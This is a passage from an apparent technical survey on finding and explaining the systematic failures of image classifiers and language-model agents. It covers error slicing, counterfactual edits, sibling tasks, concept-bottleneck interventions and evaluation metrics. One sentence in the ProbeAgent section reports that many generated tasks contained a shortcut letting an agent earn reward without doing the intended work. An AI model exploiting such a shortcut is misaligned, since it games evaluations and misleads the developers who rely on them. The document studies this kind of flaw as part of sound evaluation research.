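A developer who learns from Symbal that false mentions of handbags are associated with buses might collect more photographs of buses. If the model is responding to something else in those images, the extra photographs might not fix the error, even though the description is true and the figures are correct.

Getting from an error description to an explanation takes an argument with four steps:

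1. The sentence fits these inputs.
2. The model does worse on the inputs it fits than on other inputs.
3. Nothing else that these inputs share accounts for the gap.
4. So the property named in the sentence is why the model fails on them.

A comparison of averages is evidence for the first two steps only. The LBEE hardness score, for example, doesn't account for the images' other properties. More images can confirm that the gap is real without showing what causes it.

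### Night images with glare and motion blur

In an invented collection of 1,000 street images, only motion blur lowers the segmentation model's score. The model scores 0.45 on blurred images and 0.75 on sharp ones, regardless of lighting. Cameras need longer exposures in the dark, so most night images are blurred, and most also have glare from headlights.

| Light | Glare | Motion blur | Images | Mean score |
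|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | No | No | 760 | 0.75 |
| Day | No | Yes | 40 | 0.45 |
| Night | Yes | Yes | 160 | 0.45 |
| Night | Yes | No | 20 | 0.75 |
| Night | No | No | 20 | 0.75 |

The overall mean is 0.69. Night images average 0.51, images with glare 0.48 and blurred images 0.45. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the LBEE cut-off is 0.65, so the target set includes a true sentence about each of these three groups, but only one of the sentences names the cause of the errors.

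Picking the sentence with the lowest score would work here only if every property were equally easy to recognise. Suppose the question-answering models recognise night perfectly but detect blur in only half the blurred images, and wrongly detect it in a tenth of the sharp ones. The images labelled as blurred would then average 0.58, and night would look like the worse condition.

A better check is to compare images that differ in one property and match in the others. Sharp night images score the same as sharp day images, so darkness alone doesn't lower the score. But this comparison depends on 40 images, and it's only possible if somebody recorded the blur. If every night image were blurred and every day image sharp, no comparison of averages could separate the effect of darkness from the effect of blur. Matching images also can't rule out a property that nobody recorded, such as a dirty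 lens on the car that took the night photographs.

### Changing the property

An intervention changes the property that a description names, and little else, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Let $X_p$ be the inputs that have property $p$, and let $e_p(x)$ be input $x$ after an edit that removes it. The average effect is

$$\Delta_p = \frac{1}{|X_p|}\sum_{x \in X_p}\bigl[\omega(e_p(x)) - \omega(x)\bigr].$$

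For the 160 night images with glare and blur, removing the blur raises the mean score by 0.30, while removing the darkness or the glare does not change it. This test doesn't require a list of the images' other shared properties, because they stay the same between each original and its edited version. Replacing distracting names with "#" in Errudite was the same kind of intervention.

To test whether the property named in a description causes errors, one can remove it from inputs the model gets wrong or add it to inputs the model gets right. If removing the property corrects the answer, it was necessary for that error. If adding it causes an error, it was sufficient to produce one in that setting. The two results can differ when several properties cause errors only in combination.

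### Drawing images to order

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, used a text-to-image model, which draws pictures from descriptions, to find a combination of this kind. Their method, PromptAttack, filled in a template with a viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background for a minivan, which gave 18,720 possible descriptions. They tested 1,230, using 16 generated images for each, and chose them so that every combination of values for any three of the five properties occurred at least once.

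One of the worst descriptions specified a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 mistook 300 of 1,000 such images for snowploughs. When Metzen and colleagues changed only one property of an ordinary minivan scene, the classifier consistently recognised the minivan. They suggest that snowploughs are orange and appear in front of snowy forests more often than minivans do, and that a rear view hides the plough.

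An accurate description has to name the combination of these properties. Someone who added them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Starting from a failed image, they might find that either repainting the minivan or removing the snow restores the right answer, and could report the color alone or the snow alone as the cause.

Metzen and colleagues warn that a generated image may not show a minivan at all, in which case the classifier is right to reject it and the method reports a false failure. They take the median over the 16 images, which limits the effect of a few bad images but doesn't help when most are bad. They know of no reliable way to detect such cases without a person or some other source of correct labels. Of the images generated for orange minivans, the classifier VGG16 mistook 25 per cent for snowploughs, while ConvNeXt-B mistook only 1 per cent of the same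 images, so most of them probably did show minivans.

Some groups are hard to describe in language, such as images that share a geometric layout. PromptAttack can't find failures on a group that nobody can describe in a prompt. LBEE's methods had similar trouble with clusters that people would struggle to describe.

Metzen and colleagues also looked for real photographs that matched the description, and kept 16. The classifiers misclassified between six and eight as snowploughs, which confirms that the condition is hard outside synthetic images. But ConvNeXt-B was wrong on six of the 16, compared with 1 per cent of the generated images. The generated minivans may have looked unusually typical, or the search may have favoured photographs that resemble snowploughs. Either way, the failure rate on generated images is a poor estimate of the rate on real ones.

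### Explaining one misclassified image

The 2026 benchmark *NEMO* covers free-form explanations of why a classifier got an image wrong. Its LLM judge scores whether an explanation describes the failure factor, meaning whatever was responsible for the error. The accompanying method, SciTX, uses multimodal language models, which accept both images and text. It has four stages:

1. Observation: SciTX retrieves contrasting observations.
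2. Hypothesis: it writes several candidate explanations.
3. Experiment: it tests each candidate with a counterfactual intervention, which changes what the candidate blames.
4. Conclusion: it keeps the candidate whose intervention moves the prediction most towards the right class.

If $x$ is the original image, $x_h$ the image after the edit for hypothesis $h$, and $y$ the right class, one can write the selection rule as

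$$h^* = \arg\max_h \bigl[p(y \mid x_h) - p(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph of a cow on a beach only a 0.10 probability of showing a cow.

| Hypothesis | Edit | Probability of "cow" after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The beach misled the classifier | Replace the beach with a meadow | 0.70 |
| The cow is lying down | Make the cow stand | 0.18 |
| The picture is too dark | Brighten it | 0.12 |

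The rule selects the beach. LBEE's contrasting methods might also have suggested the beach, but they would not have tested what happens without it. SciTX can also propose a cause that isn't in any sentence set.

SciTX outperformed retrieval-based baselines and baselines with added multimodal models, and AI practitioners ranked it first in a human study. These results are evidence that it gives better explanations than the alternatives, but they don't measure how often its explanations are correct.

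The selection rule always ranks one edit first, even if all three hypotheses are wrong. If the best edit raised the probability only from 0.10 to 0.14, it would still be selected unless the method also required a minimum shift. The rule also favours edits that add evidence for the right class. Replacing the beach with a meadow may make "cow" more likely for almost any animal, whether or not the beach caused the original error. A plain grey background would be a better test of whether the beach was the cause, because it removes the beach without suggesting a cow.

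A result for one image also doesn't establish a failure mode. Csurka and colleagues distinguish LBEE from both counterfactual edits and heat maps for this reason. But edits and LBEE can complement each other. If LBEE returns "on a beach" for a cluster, a developer can replace the beach in every image of the cluster and calculate the average effect. *GIFT* (2024) already turned edits of individual images into general sentences about a classifier, then measured the causal effect of each proposed explanation on the classifier's decisions.

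### Keeping the suspected trigger and changing the rest

Editing one property of a long agent run is hard because a different action early on can change everything that follows. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) build new tasks instead. ProbeAgent extends ProbeLLM, the search for language-model failures, to agents that work in software environments.

A language model reads the record of a failed run and writes an explanation that names the wrong or missing action, where it occurred, the condition that supposedly triggered it and a correction. For example, an agent may calculate a total correctly but stop without saving the required report. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data, tools or output format. An analysis of a spreadsheet file could become a database query whose result the agent must also save. The same agent attempts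 the siblings, and a language model decides whether the same error recurs.

An error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in at least one attempt. Huang and colleagues tested 119 of 239 explanations this way before the search budget ran out.

| Outcome | Criterion | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | Recurs in at least two thirds of three or more siblings | 20 |
| Weak | Recurs in some siblings, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
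| Task-specific | Recurs in none of three or more siblings | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half described an error that never recurred. A recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the explanations with access to the full record of each run. Some of those describing one-time errors may still be correct for the original task, but a developer who accepted all 94 would often be fixing an error that happened only once.

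Chance affects the outcomes in both directions. With three siblings and three attempts at each, an error that occurs in 10 per cent of attempts has a 39 per cent chance of never appearing, and one that occurs in 30 per cent has a 73 per cent chance of meeting the criterion for agent behaviour.

The test also doesn't show that the stated trigger matters. Suppose the explanation is that the agent fails to save its report after a long calculation, when in fact it fails just as often after short ones. Every sibling includes a long calculation, so the error will recur and the explanation will appear to pass. Testing the trigger would also require siblings with a short calculation, where the error should be rarer if the trigger matters. ProbeAgent's label "agent behaviour" is appropriate because the test separates repeated errors from isolated ones but doesn't establish what triggers them.

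Most of ProbeAgent's descriptions lack even this evidence. Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software and sorted them into 565 groups, 536 of which received a description. Only 33 groups had sibling tests that met the criterion for agent behaviour, and 404 had no linked sibling test. One annotator accepted 28 of 30 descriptions as accurate for a given failure, and another accepted 26. These ratings support the claim that the descriptions fit the failures, but they don't show that the descriptions name the cause.

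Faults in the tasks can also recur. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, an automated reviewer rejected 638 candidates that had passed the execution checks. The most common fault, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent earn a reward without doing the intended work. In a manual check of 20 environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. If several sibling tasks share an unstated formatting rule, an agent can be marked as failing all of them even though it did the work correctly.

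Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, apply a similar idea to mathematics. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct five attempts at each problem in the MATH benchmark and kept the problems it always got wrong. Another language model proposed hypotheses about which concepts these problems had in common, choosing from a list in the prompt. Fu and colleagues tried five lists, from broad subjects to specific skills. For the two best hypotheses from each list, they had Llama write new problems, removed the faulty ones and tested Llama on 20.

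| Concepts in the hypothesis | New problems solved |
|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, divisibility and integer properties | 45% |
| Function evaluation and basic transformations | 55% |
| Spatial reasoning and geometric theorems | 60% |
| Geometry combined with algebra | 70% |
| The other six hypotheses | 90–95% each |

Llama solves 77 per cent of the original benchmark. If that were also its true rate on the modular arithmetic problems, it would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of solving nine or fewer out of 20, so its low score is unlikely to be due to chance. The generated problems aren't harder in general, since Llama solved at least 90 per cent of them for six of the ten hypotheses. But this also means most of the supposed weaknesses didn't produce difficult problems.

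The topic may not be the cause even where the new problems were hard. Fu and colleagues point out that Llama could be failing because of the wording, the length of the reasoning, or another skill the problem requires. In their results, problems about "function evaluation and basic transformations" had a solve rate of 55 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for "function evaluation/composition". The topics overlap heavily, so something other than function evaluation probably made the first set hard. One could test whether the wording matters by paraphrasing the problems, and whether the topic matters by changing the operation while keeping the length and wording similar.

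### Whether an outside model can explain the failure

In most of these methods, one model fails and another writes the explanation. Konforti and colleagues object that such explanations are disconnected from the failing model, and warn that they may include the biases of the model that wrote them. For a group of women that a face classifier misclassified, one earlier method returned the keyword "native" and Domino returned "man". Sammani and Deligiannis similarly object that text decoders trained on human-written rationales tend to reflect what the annotators wanted instead of the classifier's reasoning.

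The objection is strongest when nobody tests the explanation. If replacing the beach makes the classifier recognise the cow, the background affected its prediction, whichever model proposed the explanation. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) takes this approach. By design, it bypasses internal mechanisms and tests only whether behaviour under intervention is consistent with the explanation. But such a test doesn't show how the background affected the prediction, which a developer may need to know to repair the network itself.

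#### Concepts inside the classifier

CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, works with concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict a list of properties that people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then use only those predictions to choose the class. To find which concepts matter for an error, CB-SLICE changes their predicted values inside the model. The score for concept $i$ is

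$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat y),$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ is the original prediction for the classes, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent or present. $D$ measures how far the class probabilities move. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average scores, clusters the wrongly classified images by their predictions for these concepts, and describes each cluster with the concepts that most affect which cluster an image belongs to.

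The Waterbirds results show why this can be informative. A water background alone can't explain the misclassified landbirds, because the model correctly classified about 80 per cent of landbirds on water. Background is the usual explanation because landbirds in this dataset mostly appear in front of land and waterbirds in front of water. For one group, CB-SLICE found that the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94 per cent of the birds with that label are waterbirds.

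CB-SLICE can also distinguish cases where a model misreads its input from cases where it reads the input correctly but still answers wrongly. In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, it misread the right-hand 3 as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it read both digits correctly as 1 but still gave the wrong sum, because most such pairs in training were red and these weren't. The first problem calls for better recognition of the digit 3, and the second for more examples of pairs of 1s that aren't red.

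The interventions are unusually clean because software can change one concept value and leave the others untouched. But they only explain the step from concepts to class, not why the model predicted "medium size" for a small bird. The score can also underrate a confident mistake. Suppose the model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.99 and "waterbird" 0.80, and removing the concept would lower "waterbird" to 0.30. That change has a divergence of 0.58, but the formula gives it a weight of 0.01, so it adds only 0.006 to the score.

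CB-SLICE's ten most typical images per group matched the known error slices 83 per cent of the time on the jointly trained Waterbirds model, compared with 62 per cent for Domino. These figures measure how well the method groups errors, while the evidence that its explanations are faithful is mainly examples. The method also needs a concept bottleneck model and concept labels, which for Waterbirds meant 112 annotated properties of the birds as well as the backgrounds. A company with an ordinary classifier would have to build such a model, and the explanations would then apply to the new model rather than the original classifier.

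#### Neurons behind a prediction

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents TEXTER, a method that works with ordinary image classifiers. TEXTER estimates how much each neuron contributes to the predicted class and picks the six largest contributors. It then generates a "concept image" that strongly activates those neurons, converts the classifier's features for this image into CLIP's embedding space and retrieves the closest descriptions. For a photograph of a cat, an earlier method returned "cushions", which were prominent in the picture, while TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

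Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifier predicted the same class for the concept images as for the original photographs. They also tried adding a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents neural activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

| Classifier | Same class, without sparse autoencoder | Same class, with sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
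| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

With the right setup, the concept images therefore preserve much of what led to the prediction. This is partly by design, since TEXTER selects the neurons for their contribution to that class. The check also doesn't cover the text descriptions. GPT-3.5 and a vision-language model supply the 130 candidates for each image, so the explanation still depends on outside models, though they no longer determine which features matter.

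TEXTER needs the classifier's internal activity and some training images, but no concept labels. It explains predictions, whether right or wrong. If a classifier mistakes a stove for a microwave, TEXTER can suggest what in the image looked like a microwave, but that may not be what made the stove hard to recognise.

#### A feature that predicts failure without causing it

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows how an internal explanation can also be wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", and the model was right 79.7 per cent of the time. They used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to look for internal differences between failures and successes.

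The strongest feature had an average activity of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. An automatically written label linked it to cryptographic keys. The feature was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model got 42 of the 45 sentences with that object wrong, compared with 19 of the other 255. This made it plausible that the word "keys" activates a concept from computer security, which then interferes with the choice of name.

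Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation in three ways:

- They removed the feature's contribution from the model's internal activity. Accuracy on the "keys" sentences fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, or from three correct answers to two, when it should have risen.
- They predicted failures from the model's raw activity. This worked as well as using the top 100 features. A randomly chosen failure received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success about 93 per cent of the time with either method.
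- They repeated the analysis with five sets of randomly generated sentences. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75 and 93.3 per cent, but this feature was the strongest in only one of the five sets.

The failed removal rules out the simplest version of the explanation. Several features might still act together, or the interference might happen at an earlier layer. Searching for such causes requires a sparse autoencoder for the model under test. The removal result applies only to one small model, one layer and one task.

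The plain description "the object is the keys" has better causal support than the internal feature. A program chose the object at random, independently of the names and places, so the comparison is close to an experiment. But it doesn't show which property of the phrase matters. Some of the effect may come from sensible continuations such as "gave the keys to the neighbour", which would count as failures because the scoring accepted only the expected name.

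### Whether an edit can change one property alone

Turning a night photograph into a daytime one changes the sky, the shadows, the headlights and how far one can see. If the model's score rises, the edit shows that at least one of these changes matters, but not which. Brightening the pixels without adding sunlight tests a narrower claim about exposure, and can have a different result.

An editing model may also make changes that nobody requested. In the invented night images, blur alone causes the errors. If the editor sharpens an image while brightening it, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.75 and darkness appears to be responsible. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports difficulty generating unambiguous images of, for example, an animal with a different number of legs or a traffic sign with a different shape. The researchers also had an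 image model regenerate ordinary examples without changing what they showed, so that both kinds of image came from the same generator. A developer can do the same to test whether regeneration alone changes the score.

Comparing the images before and after an edit can reveal changes outside the intended region. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) makes this comparison for an edit that changes a dog's breed. It also includes a street photograph that a vision-language model dated to the 1950s, giving the cars as its reason. After an edit replaced them with cars from the late 1990s, the model answered "1990s". The new answer shows that the model uses cars as evidence, but perhaps not that they determined its original answer. Even if the clothes and shopfronts had been enough for that answer, the newer cars could still have changed it. Removing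 the cars would test whether the model needed them.

Changing a property gradually can also help. Penzel (2026) does this in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property*, measuring how strongly the prediction responds and testing whether the response is statistically significant. A steady response is harder to attribute to one bad edit, although a second property could still change along with the first. Penzel also uses real interventions captured with a camera, which avoids the editing model. For the street scenes, one could photograph the same road at dusk and after dark, each time from both a parked car and a moving one, to vary darkness and motion blur separately.

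## Measuring whether an explanation is correct

Editing images or photographing the same road repeatedly is too much work for every description a method returns, so researchers often score descriptions against reference answers. Csurka and colleagues propose four metrics for LBEE because, in their view, earlier work mostly judged descriptions by looking at examples. The evaluations of Domino and of Jain and colleagues' method are partial exceptions because they measured how often the right phrase ranked first, but they only worked for failures that the researchers had planted.

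### The four LBEE metrics

Let $C$ be the number of hard clusters, $c_i$ the images in cluster $i$, $R_i$ the sentences that a method returns for that cluster, and $R$ all the different sentences it returns. The Average Hardness Ratio (AHR) is the share of returned sentences that belong to the target set $S^*_\beta$, averaged over clusters:

$$\text{AHR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{|R_i \cap S^*_\beta|}{|R_i|}.$$

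The Average Coverage Ratio (ACR) is the average share of a cluster's images that the returned sentences fit:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{s \in R_i}\frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{x \in c_i}\Gamma(x,s).$$

The True Positive Rate (TPR) is the share of the target set that the method found. The Jaccard Index (JI) also penalises wrong sentences, because it divides by everything that is in either set:

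$$\text{TPR} = \frac{|R \cap S^*_\beta|}{|S^*_\beta|}, \qquad \text{JI} = \frac{|R \cap S^*_\beta|}{|R \cup S^*_\beta|}.$$

In this invented example, the target set has five sentences, about night, evening, tunnels, motion blur, and mud on the road. Two hard clusters contain ten images each, one of night streets and one mostly of tunnels. Three methods each return two sentences per cluster. The number in brackets is how many of the cluster's images the sentence fits.

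| Method | Night cluster | Tunnel cluster | AHR | ACR | TPR | JI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common content | Vehicle (10), night (9) | Vehicle (10), night (7) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Darkness only | Night (9), evening (8) | Night (7), evening (6) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Varied | Night (9), motion blur (3) | Tunnel (6), guard-rail (2) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

"Darkness only" has a perfect AHR because all its choices are in the target set, but it finds only two of the five sentences and never mentions tunnels. "Common content" has the best coverage but finds only one. A developer would learn most from "Varied", which has the worst coverage.

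The Jaccard Index (JI) is needed because a method can get a perfect TPR by returning every candidate sentence. On ACDC, the target set contains at most 28 of the 148 candidate sentences. A method that returned all 148 would have a TPR of 1, but its JI would be at most 0.19.

None of the metrics requires the same sentence to be both accurate for its cluster and in the target set. Suppose "Varied" had returned mud instead of motion blur for the night cluster, and none of those images showed mud. Its AHR, TPR and JI would stay the same, and its ACR would fall only from 0.50 to 0.43. A stricter score could count a sentence as correct only if it is in the target set and fits at least, say, half of the images in its cluster.

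### Automatic matches between sentences and images

All four metrics depend on $\Gamma$, the function that decides whether a sentence fits an image, because it determines both the coverage and the target set. Where suitable annotations are missing, the answer comes from the two visual question-answering models, OFA and LLaVA, which must both say yes. Csurka and colleagues compared this rule with the alternatives on WildDash 2:

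| Rule for a match | Accuracy | True matches found | Non-matches wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA says yes | 79.9% | 48.9% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA says yes | 73.1% | 62.3% | 30.4% |
| Either says yes | 70.1% | 73.5% | 35.8% |
| Both say yes | 82.9% | 37.7% | 9.5% |

They chose the last rule because it has the highest accuracy. They also wanted to reduce the influence of CLIP's own mistakes, since LLaVA uses CLIP and OFA doesn't. But accuracy is a poor measure here because most sentences don't fit most images. If 5 per cent of images showed a tunnel, a rule that always answered no would be 95 per cent accurate and find no tunnels.

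The two models also make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 4.5 per cent of the non-matches, less than half the actual figure. These rates may not be exact, however, because LLaVA's accuracy is higher than both its success rate on true matches (62.3 per cent) and its success rate on non-matches (69.6 per cent), which is impossible if all three figures come from the same count. Csurka and colleagues may have averaged them in different ways.

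Wrongly accepted images pull a sentence's hardness score towards the overall mean, as in the earlier example where the score for night rose from 0.55 to 0.68. Matches missed at random make the score noisier without changing it on average. But OFA and LLaVA probably miss objects that are hard to see, and the segmentation model may struggle with the same images, so these misses could bias the score.

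Suppose 100 images contain traffic lights. The segmentation model scores 0.70 on the 40 images where the lights are large and clear, and 0.55 on the 60 where they are small or dim. The true hardness score is 0.61, which is below the cut-off of 0.66, so the sentence about traffic lights belongs in the target set. If OFA and LLaVA recognise the lights only in the 40 clear images, the hardness score becomes 0.70 and the sentence is excluded from the target set. A method that correctly reports traffic lights then loses points.

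Conversely, if the two models often mistook reflections on dark, wet roads for rail tracks, the sentence about rail tracks could enter the target set even if the segmentation model handled real tracks well.

Missed matches also lower the measured coverage, but more for some sentences than for others. TopS, which returns the closest sentences, reached 92 per cent coverage on ACDC, so OFA and LLaVA must recognise common content such as vehicles far more often than 37.7 per cent of the time. Methods that return less obvious conditions may therefore have higher coverage than measured.

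### Why the true cause can score lower

Even with perfect matching, these metrics don't test whether an explanation identifies the cause of the model's errors. In the invented collection where only motion blur lowers the model's score, the target set contains three sentences, about night, glare and blur. A method that returns only the sentence about blur has an AHR of 1 and scores one third on both TPR and JI. A method that returns the sentences about night and glare has the same AHR but scores two thirds on both TPR and JI, although neither condition lowers the model's score.

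Csurka and colleagues make a related criticism of VisDiff, which describes differences between two sets of images. Its GPT-4 judge can check whether a stated difference is right, but not whether it is related to the model's failures. The LBEE metrics check that the model does worse on the images a sentence fits, but a sentence gets full credit even if it names a property that only occurs alongside the cause of the failures.

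### Recovering known failure patterns

Another way to test a method is to see whether it finds failure patterns that researchers already know about. Stringham and colleagues did this with the MathCAMPS skills and MMLU subjects that had met their error-ratio criterion. A language model, o3-mini, rated how well each generated description matched each known pattern:

- 1: no match
- 2: weak match
- 3: moderate match
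- 4: strong match
- 5: perfect match

For a set $P$ of known patterns and a set $G$ of generated descriptions, they define

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\,\max_{g \in G}\,\text{rating}(g,p).$$

Unlike ordinary recall, this is an average rating, so a method that finds nothing scores 1.

D5 was compared with three other methods. Direct prompting involves giving GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they have in common. IntegrAI clusters the questions and revises each cluster's description using counterexamples. The mapper-graph method builds a network of overlapping clusters and merges neighbours that contain many errors. Each method was run once with the questions alone and once with the failing model's written reasoning added. The table shows recall without and then with the reasoning, with the number of known patterns in brackets.

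| Failing model and dataset | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | 3.00 → 3.67 | 2.67 → 1.33 | 3.00 → 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS (5) | 3.67 → 3.13 | 2.40 → 2.80 | 3.13 → 2.80 | 3.00 → 3.53 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS (7) | 2.86 → 3.48 | 3.29 → 2.81 | 3.00 → 2.71 | 3.62 → 3.09 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS (4) | 3.92 → 3.00 | 3.33 → 2.42 | 3.00 → 3.25 | 3.67 → 3.33 |
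| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS (7) | 3.66 → 3.86 | 3.43 → 3.00 | 3.05 → 2.91 | 3.00 → 3.43 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths (5) | 4.47 → 4.40 | 2.93 → 2.93 | 2.40 → 3.07 | 4.53 → 3.80 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health (2) | 3.50 → 2.17 | 2.83 → 1.50 | 2.67 → 2.83 | 1.67 → 1.83 |

Stringham and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Without the reasoning, direct prompting came first or tied for first in five of the seven cases and often came close to a strong match. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25. The researchers concluded from reading examples that a description rated 4 usually has enough detail, while one rated 3 often omits something important and can mislead.

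Even a rating of 3 can be too high. For the subject virology, o3-mini gave a 3 to "requires understanding of biological or biochemical mechanisms", which would fit a large share of all health questions. The high scores on MMLU maths are also weak evidence, because all five subjects counted as failure patterns, so a method could score well just by listing the topics in the dataset.

Adding the reasoning lowered recall in 15 of the 27 comparisons and raised it in 10. Stringham and colleagues noticed that where recall fell on MathCAMPS, the descriptions tended to mention complexity or the number of steps instead of mathematical concepts. Some of those descriptions may be true, but the reference patterns are all topics, so a correct statement that the model fails on long problems would still get a low rating.

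The comparison has other limits. D5 and IntegrAI received the number of patterns to look for, which a developer wouldn't know. The three runs behind each average repeated only the rating, so they don't show how much the results would vary with newly generated descriptions. A human check found close agreement with o3-mini, but it involved one person and covered only direct prompting. Wrong descriptions also don't lower a method's score as long as a good one is among them. Stringham and colleagues say they have no automatic way to compare the full sets of patterns that methods produce.

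Zeng and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably measure how completely a method covers a real model's weaknesses without already knowing them. They therefore choose a list of weaknesses and invent test results for a hypothetical language model, with lower scores on the questions that test for those weaknesses. Then they measure how much the questions that fit the weaknesses a method reports overlap with the questions that fit the chosen ones, so "calculating with fractions" and "arithmetic with rational numbers" can count as the same weakness. They also limit how many weaknesses a method can report, so that it can't gain by listing many narrow ones.

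The test still relies on a language model to determine which questions a description fits. One of the compared methods, TextDiff, used that same procedure to select its descriptions, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this gave it an unfair advantage. The planted weaknesses also start out as sentences, so the test can't show how a method handles a real weakness that is hard to put into words.

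### Checking weaknesses on new data

A developer can also check a description without reference answers by testing whether the model still does badly on new inputs that fit it. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) split 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks into two halves. Each method searched one half for groups of questions on which the model did badly. The paper then measured, on the other half, whether the groups kept the same order of severity and how far the model's accuracy on the selected weak groups fell below its overall accuracy.

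Their own method, TIDE, builds a tree of question groups. At each branch, a language model suggests ways to divide the questions without seeing any model's answers. TIDE then favours the division in which each model's results are more consistent within groups and the models differ more from each other. They compared TIDE with TextDiff, EvalTree and QualEval, which sorts questions into a flat list of capabilities. The table shows the rank correlation between the two halves, then the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

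| Model and benchmark | TextDiff | QualEval | EvalTree | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.53; 1.7 | −0.03; 0.5 | 0.29; 22.5 | 0.95; 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 1.00; 3.5 | 0.24; 0.1 | 0.10; 12.1 | 0.90; 1.4 |
| Grok 4.20, BBQ (social bias) | 0.95; −3.0 | 0.57; 0.7 | 1.00; 1.4 | 1.00; 2.3 |

A method can rank groups consistently without finding ones where the model performs poorly. TextDiff ranked Grok's groups almost identically on both halves, but Grok scored 3 points higher on the groups identified as weak than it did overall. TIDE's ranking for DeepSeek was also stable, but DeepSeek scored only 1.4 points lower on the groups TIDE identified as weak. EvalTree's ranking for DeepSeek barely carried over from one half to the other, although it found a much larger drop.

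The correlations also seem to come from very few groups. Many of the reported values are multiples of 0.1 or 0.2, as rankings of four or five groups produce. With four groups, a random order has a one in six chance of giving a correlation of at least 0.8. The drop in accuracy is therefore more informative.

Testing a description on new data can show that it fit the original examples only by chance, but it can't show which weaknesses the method missed or whether the description gives the cause of the errors.

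### Using a language model as the judge

Many of these checks use a language model as the judge. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the researchers read only outputs that the judge had scored zero, and the mistakes they found came from treating slight differences between labels as errors. Reading only these outputs could show where the judge was too strict, but not where it was too lenient.

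*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested how well an LLM judge identifies why a model failed. Twelve language models solved school maths problems in 11 languages. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each answer was correct and quoted evidence for several predefined failure categories. In the main category, "Compositional Collapse", a model notices a necessary part of the problem but drops or misuses it. Native speakers judged a sample of 179 answers without seeing Claude's verdicts.

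Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On whether the answer was correct, Claude and the native speakers had a kappa of 0.932. They could compare the failure category on the 142 answers that the native speakers had judged wrong:

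| | Person: Collapse | Person: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude: Collapse** | 38 | 56 |
| **Claude: not Collapse** | 14 | 34 |

Claude and the native speakers agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7 per cent. Claude chose the category for 66.2 per cent of the answers and the native speakers for 36.6 per cent, so they would agree on 45.7 per cent by chance alone. Kappa is therefore only 0.093.

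#### Changing the instructions

To check whether the category was too vague to use, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers. The two sets of ratings had a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 answers that received a definite label both times, so people could apply the category fairly consistently.

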